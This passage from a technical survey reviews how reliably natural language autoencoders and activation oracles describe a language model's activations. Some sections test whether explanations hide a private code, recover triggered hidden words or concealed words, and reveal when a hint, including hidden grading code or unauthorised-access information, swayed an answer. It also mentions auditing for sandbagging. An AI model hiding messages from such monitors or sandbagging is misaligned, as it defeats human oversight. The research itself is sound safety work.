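| Similarity to a new activation, adjusted for the average activation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Judge identifies the concept behind a vector, out of ten choices | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Texts name the unstated link in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |
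| Texts name the unstated concept in a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |

The first row favours the MAEM because an NLA writes descriptions, which need not resemble the passage. The difference between the MAEM and the NLA in the second row is small enough that it could be due to chance. The NLA was clearly better at naming unstated links, though its texts were about four times as long.

Another test, like Dingeto's stories, used contents that the researchers knew. They made 32 small modifications to the model, and each made it produce certain words after a trigger word, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each modification adds one direction to the residual stream. The MAEM, when given that direction, named at least one of the hidden words in 85% of its texts, compared with 2% for the search on the half of the modifications that the search covered fully. The 85% is an upper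 bound because the team tried each direction and its opposite and kept the better result. Sixteen other modifications were triggered by three-digit codes, and the MAEM never recovered a code.

### Whether several texts can still pass

In principle, an exact match would identify the original text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that different inputs to a transformer language model lead to different activations, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Only the complete original passage would therefore get a perfect score. But a MAEM's texts only approximate the activation, and many texts can do so about equally well. A direction such as a concept vector may have no exactly matching text.

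One of the activations in the MAEM tests came from a passage about the financial crisis of 2008–2009 as a test of fund managers, ending with "Additionally". The MAEM's best texts all ended with the same word and had almost the same score:

- A period of data leaves out the 2008 crisis (0.81).
- The data leave out the recession caused by the 2020 pandemic (0.81).
- A ten-year period still includes 2009, an unusual year for shares (0.81).

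These accounts of the original passage contradict one another, but they all describe a market shock and its place in a financial record, which is roughly right. *InversionView* (2024), an earlier method of this type, defines the content of an activation as whatever is shared by all the inputs whose activations lie within a small distance of it. Here that rule would keep the market shock and discard the year.

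The rule fails if the texts share a mistake. For another activation, taken from a sentence about the milk of different mothers, the MAEM's four best texts all described gut bacteria instead, with scores of 0.87 or 0.88. When a question referred indirectly to Brazil as the home of Carnival, seven of eight texts named Jamaica. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that a MAEM's texts for one SAE feature vary less than passages from a web search. Agreement among the texts may therefore reflect the MAEM's biases, and a fair test would also use other methods to find passing texts.

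A higher score doesn't always mean a more informative text either. For the directions that produced hidden words, the MAEM's best texts averaged a similarity of 0.066, about the same as for random directions. The search found texts that averaged 0.088, but they almost never contained the hidden words.

Finally, the examples have to be interpreted. For one SAE feature, the MAEM wrote several sentences about analyses that identified dozens of known compounds, and one of these sentences activated the feature more strongly than anything in the web text. A language model given these sentences described the feature as about compounds. Given web passages instead, it described the feature as about scientific findings in general. This second description predicted the feature's activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 62% for the first.

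*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) also separates the example from its interpretation. Its method reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a different, unchanged model then answers questions about the reconstruction. An auditor can read the reconstruction and check whether an answer follows from it. But if the reconstruction has replaced milk with gut bacteria, the answer will be wrong even if it follows from the reconstructed text.

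## Audits of released verbalizers

Researchers who audit a released NLA have no list of what its activations contain, whereas Dingeto had one for the template stories. They can compare explanations with the input text, edit an explanation to see whether the reconstruction changes, or test what a reader can learn from an explanation. Success rates on these checks range from about 2% to 96%, largely because the checks measure different things.

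### Anthropic's checks on its own explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each explanation into claims and compared them with the passage. Some claims described themes, such as the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty. Others named entities, such as the historical figure Jungjong, or gave specific details, such as quotations. The passage supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details. Haiku was generally reliable but misjudged some claims.

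Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. One explanation named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, as a source. The passage didn't mention the annals, but it was about Korean historical records, so the guess was sensible. The claim could also be right about the activation, because a model processing text about Korean records may represent the annals before the text names them. Haiku compared claims only with the passage and would count this one as false, so the check may understate how well the explanations describe the activations.

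Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims, and writing quality steadily declined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that could help a reader pick out the true claims.

The first was the effect of deleting a claim on the reconstructor's output. Deleting true claims had a larger effect on average, but the results for individual explanations were too noisy to determine whether a given claim was true.

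The team also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often claims in the final token's explanation appeared in the other nine. True claims recurred more often than false ones. This makes sense because the verbalizer samples its words at random, so it is unlikely to invent the same detail twice, whereas a fact present in all ten activations has ten chances to appear. But all ten explanations come from one verbalizer, and if it tends to associate Korean history with a particular king, that king may recur whether or not the passage mentions him. Checking for repetition is therefore better at exposing random inventions than systematic errors.

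The team also found strong agreement between the explanations and the SAE features active at the same point. They caution that this agreement is hard to measure because the explanations are more specific than most features. For example, a feature for historical records would fit an explanation about arrests in 1519 or in 1619. The agreement therefore mainly supports the explanations' themes, which were already their most accurate part.

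The same explanation often contains both true and false content. Denamganaï cites the WorkspaceBench evaluation, which tested NLAs and other methods on words that Qwen3.6-27B needed but never wrote. For instance, the model has to work out "iron" before it can answer "Fe" when asked for the chemical symbol of element 26. The NLA explanations contained much of this unstated content, but nearly every one also included a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

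### Rewriting explanations to find hidden codes

If information were hidden in the exact wording of an NLA's explanations, paraphrasing them should destroy it and lower the score. Paraphrasing the Claude NLAs' explanations, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French had little effect. The effect also didn't grow during training, which it would have if a code were gradually developing.

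Summarising the explanation in two or three sentences also lowered the FVE substantially, as did removing claims that contradicted one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both drops because the changes remove information. However, two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the second drop may mean that some false claims were improving the reconstruction.

Dingeto ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstruction score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

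| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor relies almost entirely on content words, and synonyms work nearly as well as the original words. This would be expected of a reconstructor that reads ordinary English.

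In Anthropic's tests, shuffling individual words did much more damage than shuffling whole paragraphs. Denamganaï found the same with a different measure, on which 1 means that the reconstruction moved as far as if the explanation had described another conversation. A paraphrase by an outside model typically caused damage of 0.021, and shuffling the words caused 0.152. Denamganaï concludes that any convention shared by the verbalizer and reconstructor mostly concerns word order. But word order also carries ordinary meaning, as in "the user corrects the assistant" and "the assistant corrects the user", so a reconstructor with no private conventions should also do worse on shuffled text.

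A more specific test compared replacement words chosen by the outside model with replacements that the verbalizer itself had ranked highly. When both changed the same amount of wording, the outside model's replacements caused 0.073 more damage (p = 0.041), which suggests a small private convention. About 5% of the outside model's paraphrases caused damage above 0.25 even though a judge had found no change in meaning, so a person reading such an explanation could not tell that its exact wording mattered.

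### Changing one claim at a time

A good paraphrase keeps a false date, so testing whether the score depends on individual facts requires changing the facts. Dingeto applied the grounding test from the template stories to 1,517 specific claims in the Qwen2.5-7B NLA's explanations of web text. Here a language model changed one claim at a time and left the rest of the explanation as it was.

At a threshold of 0.05, 2.1% of the claims were grounded (95% confidence interval 1.5% to 2.9%). A threshold of 0.02 gave 4.2%, and 0.10 gave 1.6%. For nearly all the claims, the reconstructor did about as well with an altered version of the fact as with the original.

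The result depends on editing only the intended claim. The model used for the reported figures did this 99.3% of the time, while a different model did so 68.4% of the time and often rewrote nearby text. These extra changes also lowered the score, which made claims look grounded about seven times as often.

Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound because the test misses some information that the activation encodes. In a control test, Dingeto added candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by their effect on the score. When the activation definitely encoded a topic, this method picked it out only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This estimate is rough because topics and specific facts may behave differently.

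Repetition could also hide how much a claim contributes to the reconstruction. One explanation by the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, written for an unfinished rhyme, uses the word "rabbit" more than ten times. If a single mention were changed, the others would still give the reconstructor plenty of evidence for "rabbit".

Small contributions can also add up. In the earlier experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once lowered the FVE by about 0.2. The two results are compatible. If an explanation had twenty details that each contributed 0.01, none would pass even the lowest threshold, but together they would contribute 0.2. The results could also differ because the earlier NLA's reconstructor relied more on details.

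An ungrounded claim can still be true, so the figure also does not mean that 98% of the claims were false. In the template story, the explanation correctly named Mia, but changing her name hardly affected the score. An auditor who kept only the grounded claims would discard some true ones and might keep false ones that serve as a private code.

Dingeto sampled five explanations for each activation and had a judge choose the most accurate one, but this lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Choosing among the five can't help much if they all contain invented details.

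Verbalizers invent details partly because the activations seem to contain few specific facts. Dingeto trained linear probes to recover the specific facts and the general meaning of a passage from a single activation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, the probes recovered about 6% of the specifics and 18% of the general meaning. Averaging the activations from many positions raised the score for general meaning to as much as 50%, so a good deal of information is spread across the passage and missing from any one activation.

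Probing other layers between 16 and 27 did not recover more of the specifics. For 316 false claims whose correct answer was a single token, the logit lens placed that token among its top 50 candidates in 0.6% of cases at the NLA's layer and 10.1% at layer 27, close to the output. Some facts therefore become easier to read later in the model, but neither method found most of the missing ones at any layer.

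### How much information retrieval needs

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* reports a 95.7% success rate on its retrieval test, far above Dingeto's 2%, but the test only required that the activation reconstructed from a description be closer to the original than to any of the other 999 candidates. The original was among the five nearest candidates in 99.1% of cases.

Picking one item out of 1,000 takes little information. Ten yes/no answers can distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ items, so the test needs only about

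$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}.$$

Chalnev's descriptions were 128 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry up to about 17 bits, so a description can carry at most about 2,200. Fluent English is far more predictable and carries less, but at a rough guess of 4 bits per token, a description could still carry about 500 bits. It could therefore use 2% of that capacity to identify the activation and be wrong in everything else.

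In practice, a verbalizer needs slightly more than 10 bits because it isn't given the other activations in the pool. Suppose it sorted activations into equally common categories. It would need roughly 23,000 categories, or between 14 and 15 bits, for an activation to have a category to itself about 96% of the time. Thirty topics, thirty types of document and thirty possible last words would be enough, since they give 27,000 combinations.

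The information in the explanations doesn't have to be true to pass the test either. The test compares only activations and reconstructions, so a consistently relabelled NLA would get the same result. The NLA trained from deliberately false texts in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* had a nearly normal FVE, so an NLA like it might also do well.

### Choosing between a true account and similar false ones

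Denamganaï designed a test closer to an auditor's task. A reader receives an explanation and several short accounts of a conversation, and has to pick the true account. The test used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on about 100 real conversations with AI assistants. For each conversation, the NLA explained a single activation near the end.

To create the accounts, a language model read the conversation and described its topic, its genre, what the user did, or what the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight rival accounts by changing one or two claims. In one case, the true account described a user writing a "reality-shifting" adventure, and a rival account described a "time-traveling" adventure instead.

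Denamganaï kept a rival account only if its new words did not appear in the conversation and a judge given the conversation chose the true account over it, whichever of the two was presented first. Both orders were tested because the judge was strongly biased toward the first account. When it compared two true accounts, it gave the first an average probability of 0.69.

The basic score is the share of rivals that a reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. But editing can leave traces, and a reader may recognise the original account without using the explanation at all. Denamganaï measured this by giving the reader an explanation of a different conversation. The score with the wrong explanation is the floor, and the gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right explanation covers:

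$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

A language model scored 0.615 when it read the Qwen NLA's explanations and 0.563 when it read explanations of other conversations. The gain of 0.052 is about 12% of the 0.437 between the lower score and a perfect score of 1.

Denamganaï also ran an easier version, called identification, in which the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. The table gives the gains for Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account while the alternatives keep their original wording.

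| How the accounts were ranked | Identifying the conversation | Rejecting similar false accounts | The same, with the true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| A language model reads the explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's reconstructor compares each account with the explanation | 58% | 18% | 2%, not significant |
| The NLA's reconstructor compares each account with the activation | 60% | 18% | 2%, not significant |
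| A linear probe reads the activation | 74% | 17% | 5%, not significant |

Every method in the table could usually match an account to its conversation, but without the transcript, none was good at detecting whether every detail was right. When the true account was reworded, only the language models kept a significant gain. The gains of the reconstructor and the probe disappeared, which suggests that they had mostly responded to the original wording.

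The Gemma NLA did better but showed the same pattern. A language model gained 26% from its explanations with the original wording and 25% with the paraphrase. No method using an explanation or activation gained more than 28%, whereas the transcript allowed a perfect ranking.

The near-perfect result for the transcript is partly due to selection, since Denamganaï had discarded any rival that a judge with the transcript preferred. But a much simpler model, trained only to decide whether one text implies another, also gained 63% from the transcript, so the transcript stated the relevant facts plainly enough for a weak model to find.

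Much of this detail was probably missing from the activation. The linear probe predicts a numerical summary of the conversation and compares that prediction with each account. When Denamganaï replaced the prediction with the exact summary, the gain rose from 17% to 81% with the original wording, and from 5% to 60% with the paraphrase. The comparison method was therefore good enough, but the probe could recover little of the required detail from the activation.

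The test may also be somewhat unfair to the NLA. Its explanations are not summaries, and its training doesn't require them to mention whether an adventure involves time travel. In the Gemma examples that Denamganaï inspected, the explanations mostly described the format and plan of the coming reply. A low gain doesn't show whether an explanation got a detail wrong or omitted it. In either case, an auditor who relied on the explanation could not have rejected the false account.

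Private conventions don't explain these low gains. When Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors, Gemma's gained 0.3 percentage points more than Qwen's from the Qwen NLA's explanations, well within the margin of error. With the Gemma NLA's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's when the true account had its original wording, but 18 points less when it was paraphrased. Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. Both NLAs failed to separate similar accounts, whether or not they showed signs of a private convention.

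Other ways of turning activations into text did not do much better. A language model gained 19% from an activation oracle's answers for Gemma, compared with at most 7% from the logit lens. The oracle received only the prompt "Describe this text" and read a layer it had not been trained on, so this did not test its best performance. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, an audit of released oracles for Qwen3 models, reports that their answers were often too vague to check and that the oracles confidently made up details when pressed for specifics.

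### A hint that changed the answer

The accounts in the lineups described facts that anyone could check in the transcript. Auditors have more reason to use an NLA to learn about the model's processing, so Denamganaï also tested whether explanations reveal that a hint caused an answer.

Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, once without a hint and once with each of four kinds of hint. The hints were a professor's opinion, metadata that listed an answer, the code of a hidden grading function, and information from unauthorised access to a system. In one example, the model answered B without a hint and D when a professor favoured D, so the hint changed its answer. In the matching control, the professor favoured B and the model again answered B. The model gave the suggested letter in both transcripts with hints, so only the run without a hint can show which hint changed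 the answer.

The reader had to choose between an account stating that the hint drove the answer and one stating that the answer was the model's own. A reader who knew the subject could partly rely on whether the answer was correct, because every hint that changed an answer pointed to a wrong option, while the model's own answers were often right. Denamganaï therefore also ran the analysis on only the cases where the hint pointed to a wrong option.

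A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish cases in which the hint had changed the answer from control cases. Given one of each, it ranked the former higher 73% of the time on general-knowledge questions and 72% of the time on questions about hazardous science and cybersecurity, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 87% and 76%.

The explanations of these activations contained almost none of this information. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The explanations described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. No method of using them to rank the two accounts gained more than 8%, and using text from the activation oracle or the logit lens instead didn't help.

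The Qwen verbalizer could describe hints from activations at other positions. When it received the activation from the hint's last token, its explanations referred to the professor's opinion or the grading code. But they did so whether or not the hint later changed the answer, and the probe could hardly distinguish the two cases at that position. An auditor who read every explanation would learn that the model had represented the hint, but not whether the hint had affected its answer.

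The probe's figures for Qwen are probably slightly too high, because Denamganaï chose the position where the probe did best out of nine for that model. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies being swayed, such as low confidence in the answer. To make the two groups similar in difficulty, Denamganaï kept only the general-knowledge questions that Qwen got wrong on its own, and the probe's success rate on these was 84%. This makes low confidence a less likely explanation, but the figure comes from only 14 questions.

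### Which failures come from non-uniqueness

Taken together, these audits suggest that three different problems make explanations unreliable.

The Qwen NLA probably gets so many names, dates and quotations wrong mainly because the activations don't contain them, although linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form. If an activation has lost the year of an event, neither "1519" nor "1619" is a correct reading of it, and the best explanation would leave out the year. Better training might teach the verbalizer to do that, but it could not recover the year. To find the year, an auditor would have to look at a different layer or position, or at the transcript.

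The verbalizer's explanation can also omit a fact that the activation contains, as it did with the hint. An omission alone doesn't make the answer non-unique, because an explanation that describes only the question and one that adds the effect of the hint could both be true.

Non-identifiability in the strict sense requires two incompatible explanations that pass the same test about equally well. If the activation contains enough information to determine which one is true, the test is at fault. Dingeto's audit found many pairs with nearly equal scores, since most claims could be changed without lowering the score much. But it did not establish for each pair whether the activation contained the fact on which the two explanations differed, so we can't tell how many pairs show a fault in the test.

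In the hint experiment, Denamganaï gave each of the two accounts to the Qwen NLA's reconstructor and compared each reconstruction with the original activation. On the questions that Qwen got wrong on its own, the true account produced the closer reconstruction 49% of the time, no better than chance. The probe shows that these activations contained relevant information, so the reconstruction score seems not to have distinguished a true account from its opposite. The main doubt is that the reconstructor was trained on full explanations and might have done better with text like that than with one-sentence accounts.

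A stronger test would take facts that a probe can read reliably, write their true and false versions into full explanations, and compare the scores. Dingeto did something similar with RECAP on Pythia-160M, where a well-chosen false word barely lowered the score although a probe could still detect it. None of these audits runs such a test on a released NLA.

The released NLAs convey broad topics much more reliably than the mathematics guarantees. A reconstruction score can't rule out that an NLA has swapped the meanings of its words throughout, using "trademark" to mean "recipe", for example. But a language model that reads the explanations as ordinary English can usually match them to the right conversation, which would be impossible if the meanings were swapped in this way. The remaining ambiguity is about details, causes and motives.

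Comparing different methods on the same activation could also reveal incompatible answers. Denamganaï split the Gemma NLA's explanations and the activation oracle's answers into short concepts and checked whether the other text supported each one. The NLA's explanation did not support 71% of the oracle's concepts, and the oracle's answer did not support 84% of the NLA's. Much of this mismatch may come from a difference in focus, since the oracle tended to describe the conversation while the NLA described the coming reply. The comparison doesn't show how often the two methods gave incompatible answers, because it did not separate concepts that the other text contradicted from those it left out.

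## Comparisons with readers that never see the activation

A correct explanation may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge instead of the activation, as in the earlier example of the country Alice comes from. Researchers try to tell these two sources apart by comparing the verbalizer with readers that never receive the activation.

### The logic of the control

The simplest comparison is to give an ordinary language model the input text and ask it the same question. If it does as well as the verbalizer, the verbalizer's success doesn't show that it learned anything from the activation beyond the wording of the prompt. The verbalizer may still have learned more, since the two models could reach the same answer in different ways.

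The verbalizer does not receive the prompt, but it may in effect rebuild the prompt from the activations and answer from the rebuilt text. Researchers call this text inversion. To test for it, they can train a separate model to rebuild prompts from activations, then give the rebuilt text to an ordinary model that receives no activations.

Li and colleagues made both comparisons for Patchscopes and for a verbalizer trained with LatentQA. They used questions about well-known facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The table gives the average over six kinds of fact. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for every role except the rebuilding in the last row, for which they used T5, a smaller model.

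| What the answering model receives | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Activations from every token, after LatentQA training | 0.64 |
| One activation, through Patchscopes | 0.38 |
| The input text | 0.64 |
| Text rebuilt from every token's activation | 0.64 |
| Text rebuilt from one activation | 0.31 |

With Ministral-8B, the text reader scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes had the advantage of one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer, with credit if any attempt contained the answer. With a single attempt, it scored about 0.10, well below the model that read rebuilt text.

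The LatentQA verbalizer beat the text reader on athletes' sports, by 0.84 to 0.76, but the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which penalised the wordier text reader. These questions can show whether activations retain the prompt, but not whether a verbalizer's answers contain anything the target model added to the prompt.

### Whose knowledge the answer reflects

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names. The LatentQA verbalizer, which had not seen the biographies, named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the names and the attributes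 were made-up words, every method scored zero on every attribute.

In the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target model had learned, so the verbalizer seems to have guessed countries from names.

The researchers then trained the verbalizer on made-up people. The LatentQA verbalizer was right 24% of the time on average when the target model had also been trained on facts about them, and 27% when it had not. In the second case, a faithful verbalizer, one that described only what the activations encoded, could have been right only by luck. Luck probably did contribute, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. A linear probe on the activations of the target trained on the facts averaged only 25%, so there may not have been much information for a verbalizer to extract.

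Better training can partly overcome the problem. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test and used it to test activation oracles that had never seen the biographies. The target model read only "My name is" and a name. Accuracy rose from about 5% for untrained open models to about 14% for fully trained oracles, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open target models still did far better when asked directly, answering over 80% of open-ended questions correctly.

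In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence against text inversion. They fine-tuned copies of a model to conceal different words ("moon", "ship" or "snow") and gave all the copies the same prompts, which contained none of the words. They then used the original model's released NLA verbalizer to explain the copies' activations. At positions where the text was identical, the verbalizer named the copy's own word 12–25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's weights could show which word a copy was concealing, so this information must have come from the activations.

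Such cases are unusual. Under Denamganaï's definitions, reading activations can beat reading the transcript only for secrets that fine-tuning adds. Narrow fine-tuning may also leave traces that are easier to read than a model's ordinary knowledge.

### Text inversion in activation oracles

Activation oracles are especially prone to text inversion because about 600,000 of their million training examples involve predicting the words before or after an activation. Suppose a model is about to revise a calculation, and an oracle describes the model as uncertain about modular arithmetic. If the words "modular arithmetic" appear just before that point, the oracle may only have recovered those words from the activation.

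Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed tests in which nearby text can't supply the answer. In one, Qwen3-32B received either a complete problem or a version with information missing. For example, the complete version of one problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete version gave only its area. The researchers chose fragments of the model's reasoning that could appear in either case, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict for the complete and incomplete versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the complete problems.

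This is good evidence that the oracle's verdicts depended on the words. It is weaker evidence that the oracle missed something in the activations, because Qwen may not have detected that the problem was incomplete.

The team also tested whether an oracle could tell when a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer. Given one influenced case and one uninfluenced case, the oracle ranked the influenced one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 77% for a probe scored on its own training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* replies that weak results on such tasks come largely from oracles' tendency to answer "No". On a similar task, an oracle's yes/no answers were right half the time, but its relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No" ranked the cases correctly 83% of the time. This tendency can't explain the 60% figure, which was already a ranking score. But that figure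 comes from only 20 prompts, so the disagreement may partly be noise.

Oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those that a language model could have worked out from the preceding text. The researchers then edited earlier reasoning in 15 cases to change the reason for backtracking, without changing the words at the tested position. In one case, the model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity before the edit and by the last digit after it. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared immediately before the tested words. Every correct update similarly repeated a nearby keyword.

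An oracle can also answer without using the activation. Qwen models contain information about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but they often refuse to discuss those subjects. An oracle built from Qwen could describe the information that the model withheld, but so could an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more when it received no activation. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that oracle training made the model less likely to refuse. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of their work, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

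One result does suggest that the oracle gets information beyond the text. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the target model's activations, the oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the output did not.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to discourage inversion by training oracles to answer questions about the later part of a model's reasoning from activations in the earlier part. These oracles improved on a test that presents identical words from different contexts. The strictest control is a model trained on the same questions but given the text instead of the activations. The team ran this comparison once and found similar performance, but they were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence.

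### How strong the text reader is

The outcome of an input-only comparison also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was in either case. The explanations therefore helped Qwen with information that a stronger model could get from the text.

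Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that a strong text reader left no measurable room for improvement. They collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

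Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same overall result. The tools sometimes changed the predictions, but helpful and misleading outputs cancelled out.

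The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but among the edits that mattered, they described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. This test is more demanding than recalling facts, and explanations that do not improve on the transcript are not necessarily false. They might be accurate but redundant, or describe something other than the cause in question.

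### Whether models explain themselves best

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the privileged access hypothesis, which states that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained for the same task. If a verbalizer relied only on general knowledge, a more capable model should instead explain activations better than a copy of the target.

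Several models were trained to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested on new features and on ordinary activations. A model whose activations differ in size from Llama's needs a projection matrix to convert Llama's activations to its own size. This matrix was either initialized randomly or trained beforehand to match the two models' activations on the same text.

In the table, the feature score is a judge's rating of how closely a description matches the reference label. The activation score measures how well a description predicts where the vector is active in text. Both scores are out of 100.

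| Explainer | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of the target | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 64 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained projection | 74 | 34 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 59 | 39 |

Text inversion does not easily explain these results, because an SAE feature has no single prompt to reconstruct. The copy also did much better than a method that reused the closest known label, so it had learned something general about reading the target's activations.

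But the advantage seems to come mainly from a shared format. Llama-3-8B, a different model, did as well as the copy. Pretraining the projection raised the larger model's score on ordinary activations 2.7-fold. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this pattern follows from the architecture, because a model already works with activations in its own format, while another model has to learn to convert them. On this view, the results are not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

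A good enough converter should then remove much of the advantage. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a small adapter for each target model and reports results competitive with self-explanation across several model families. Li and colleagues had found that, without such an adapter, a Ministral verbalizer named athletes' sports from Llama activations 20% of the time, compared with 84% for a Llama verbalizer.

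Li, Guo and colleagues found that self-explanation also had an advantage on two other tasks. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the exact effect of replacing one of Qwen's activations 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama. The copy predicted the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama. The second result may not require access to internal states, because the explainer sees the question, and a copy of Qwen that ignores the hint is likely to choose the same answer as Qwen does without it.

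Barez and colleagues also cite a negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than they predicted that of other models. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

Fine-tuning that involves a concept can even make an oracle worse at reporting it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that failed to name the concept involved in their own training and were usually confident in their wrong answers. An ordinary oracle could still recover the concept, and a linear probe could find it inside the failing oracle. A verbalizer's weights can therefore suppress correct information as well as supply information the activation lacks.

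### Questions that suggest their answers

An oracle's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording shifted their scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. For example, a researcher testing whether the model was deliberately giving poor answers could ask the open question "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or could suggest a motive by asking whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern.

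The oracles also confidently invented explanations. When one examined a request about bypassing electronic locks, it claimed that users had chosen the term "C4YOURSELF" to be memorable. Others, which had first trained on two or three million examples of reproducing earlier text, kept doing so instead of answering when asked about hints in a model's reasoning.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) sorts wrong answers in a similar way. Some repeat a word from the oracle's question, such as "secret", while others repeat a word from the target model's prompt, such as "password". The paper also found that an oracle for Gemma-2-9B was right 22% of the time in free text and 59% of the time when choosing from given options. Options make guessing easier, but a gap this large suggests that free-text answers often left out information the oracle could use.

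Sampling several answers helps expose random inventions, as checking for repetition does with NLAs. On a secret-word task in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, single answers were right 47% of the time. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94%, but discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

### Whether unprompted text is better evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that these problems favour NLAs. If an auditor asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests a plausible answer. An NLA receives no such question, so an unexpected mention of Russian should be stronger evidence.

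The argument depends on how often each method would produce the claim if it were false. In symbols, a mention multiplies the odds that the activation represents Russian by

$$\frac{P(\text{mention} \mid \text{represented})}{P(\text{mention} \mid \text{not represented})}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an oracle answers "yes" for 90% of activations that represent Russian and 60% of those that don't. A "yes" multiplies the odds that an activation represents Russian by only 1.5. If an NLA mentions Russian for 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, a mention multiplies the odds by 20. However, the absence of a mention lowers the odds by only about a fifth, while a "no" from the oracle cuts them to a quarter.

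Some measurements support the argument. When asked directly, the oracle wrongly reported missing information in 59% of complete problems. By contrast, the NLA verbalizers that Torrielli and colleagues tested named the right hidden word at least four times as often as a wrong one. In five transcripts where Claude switched languages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

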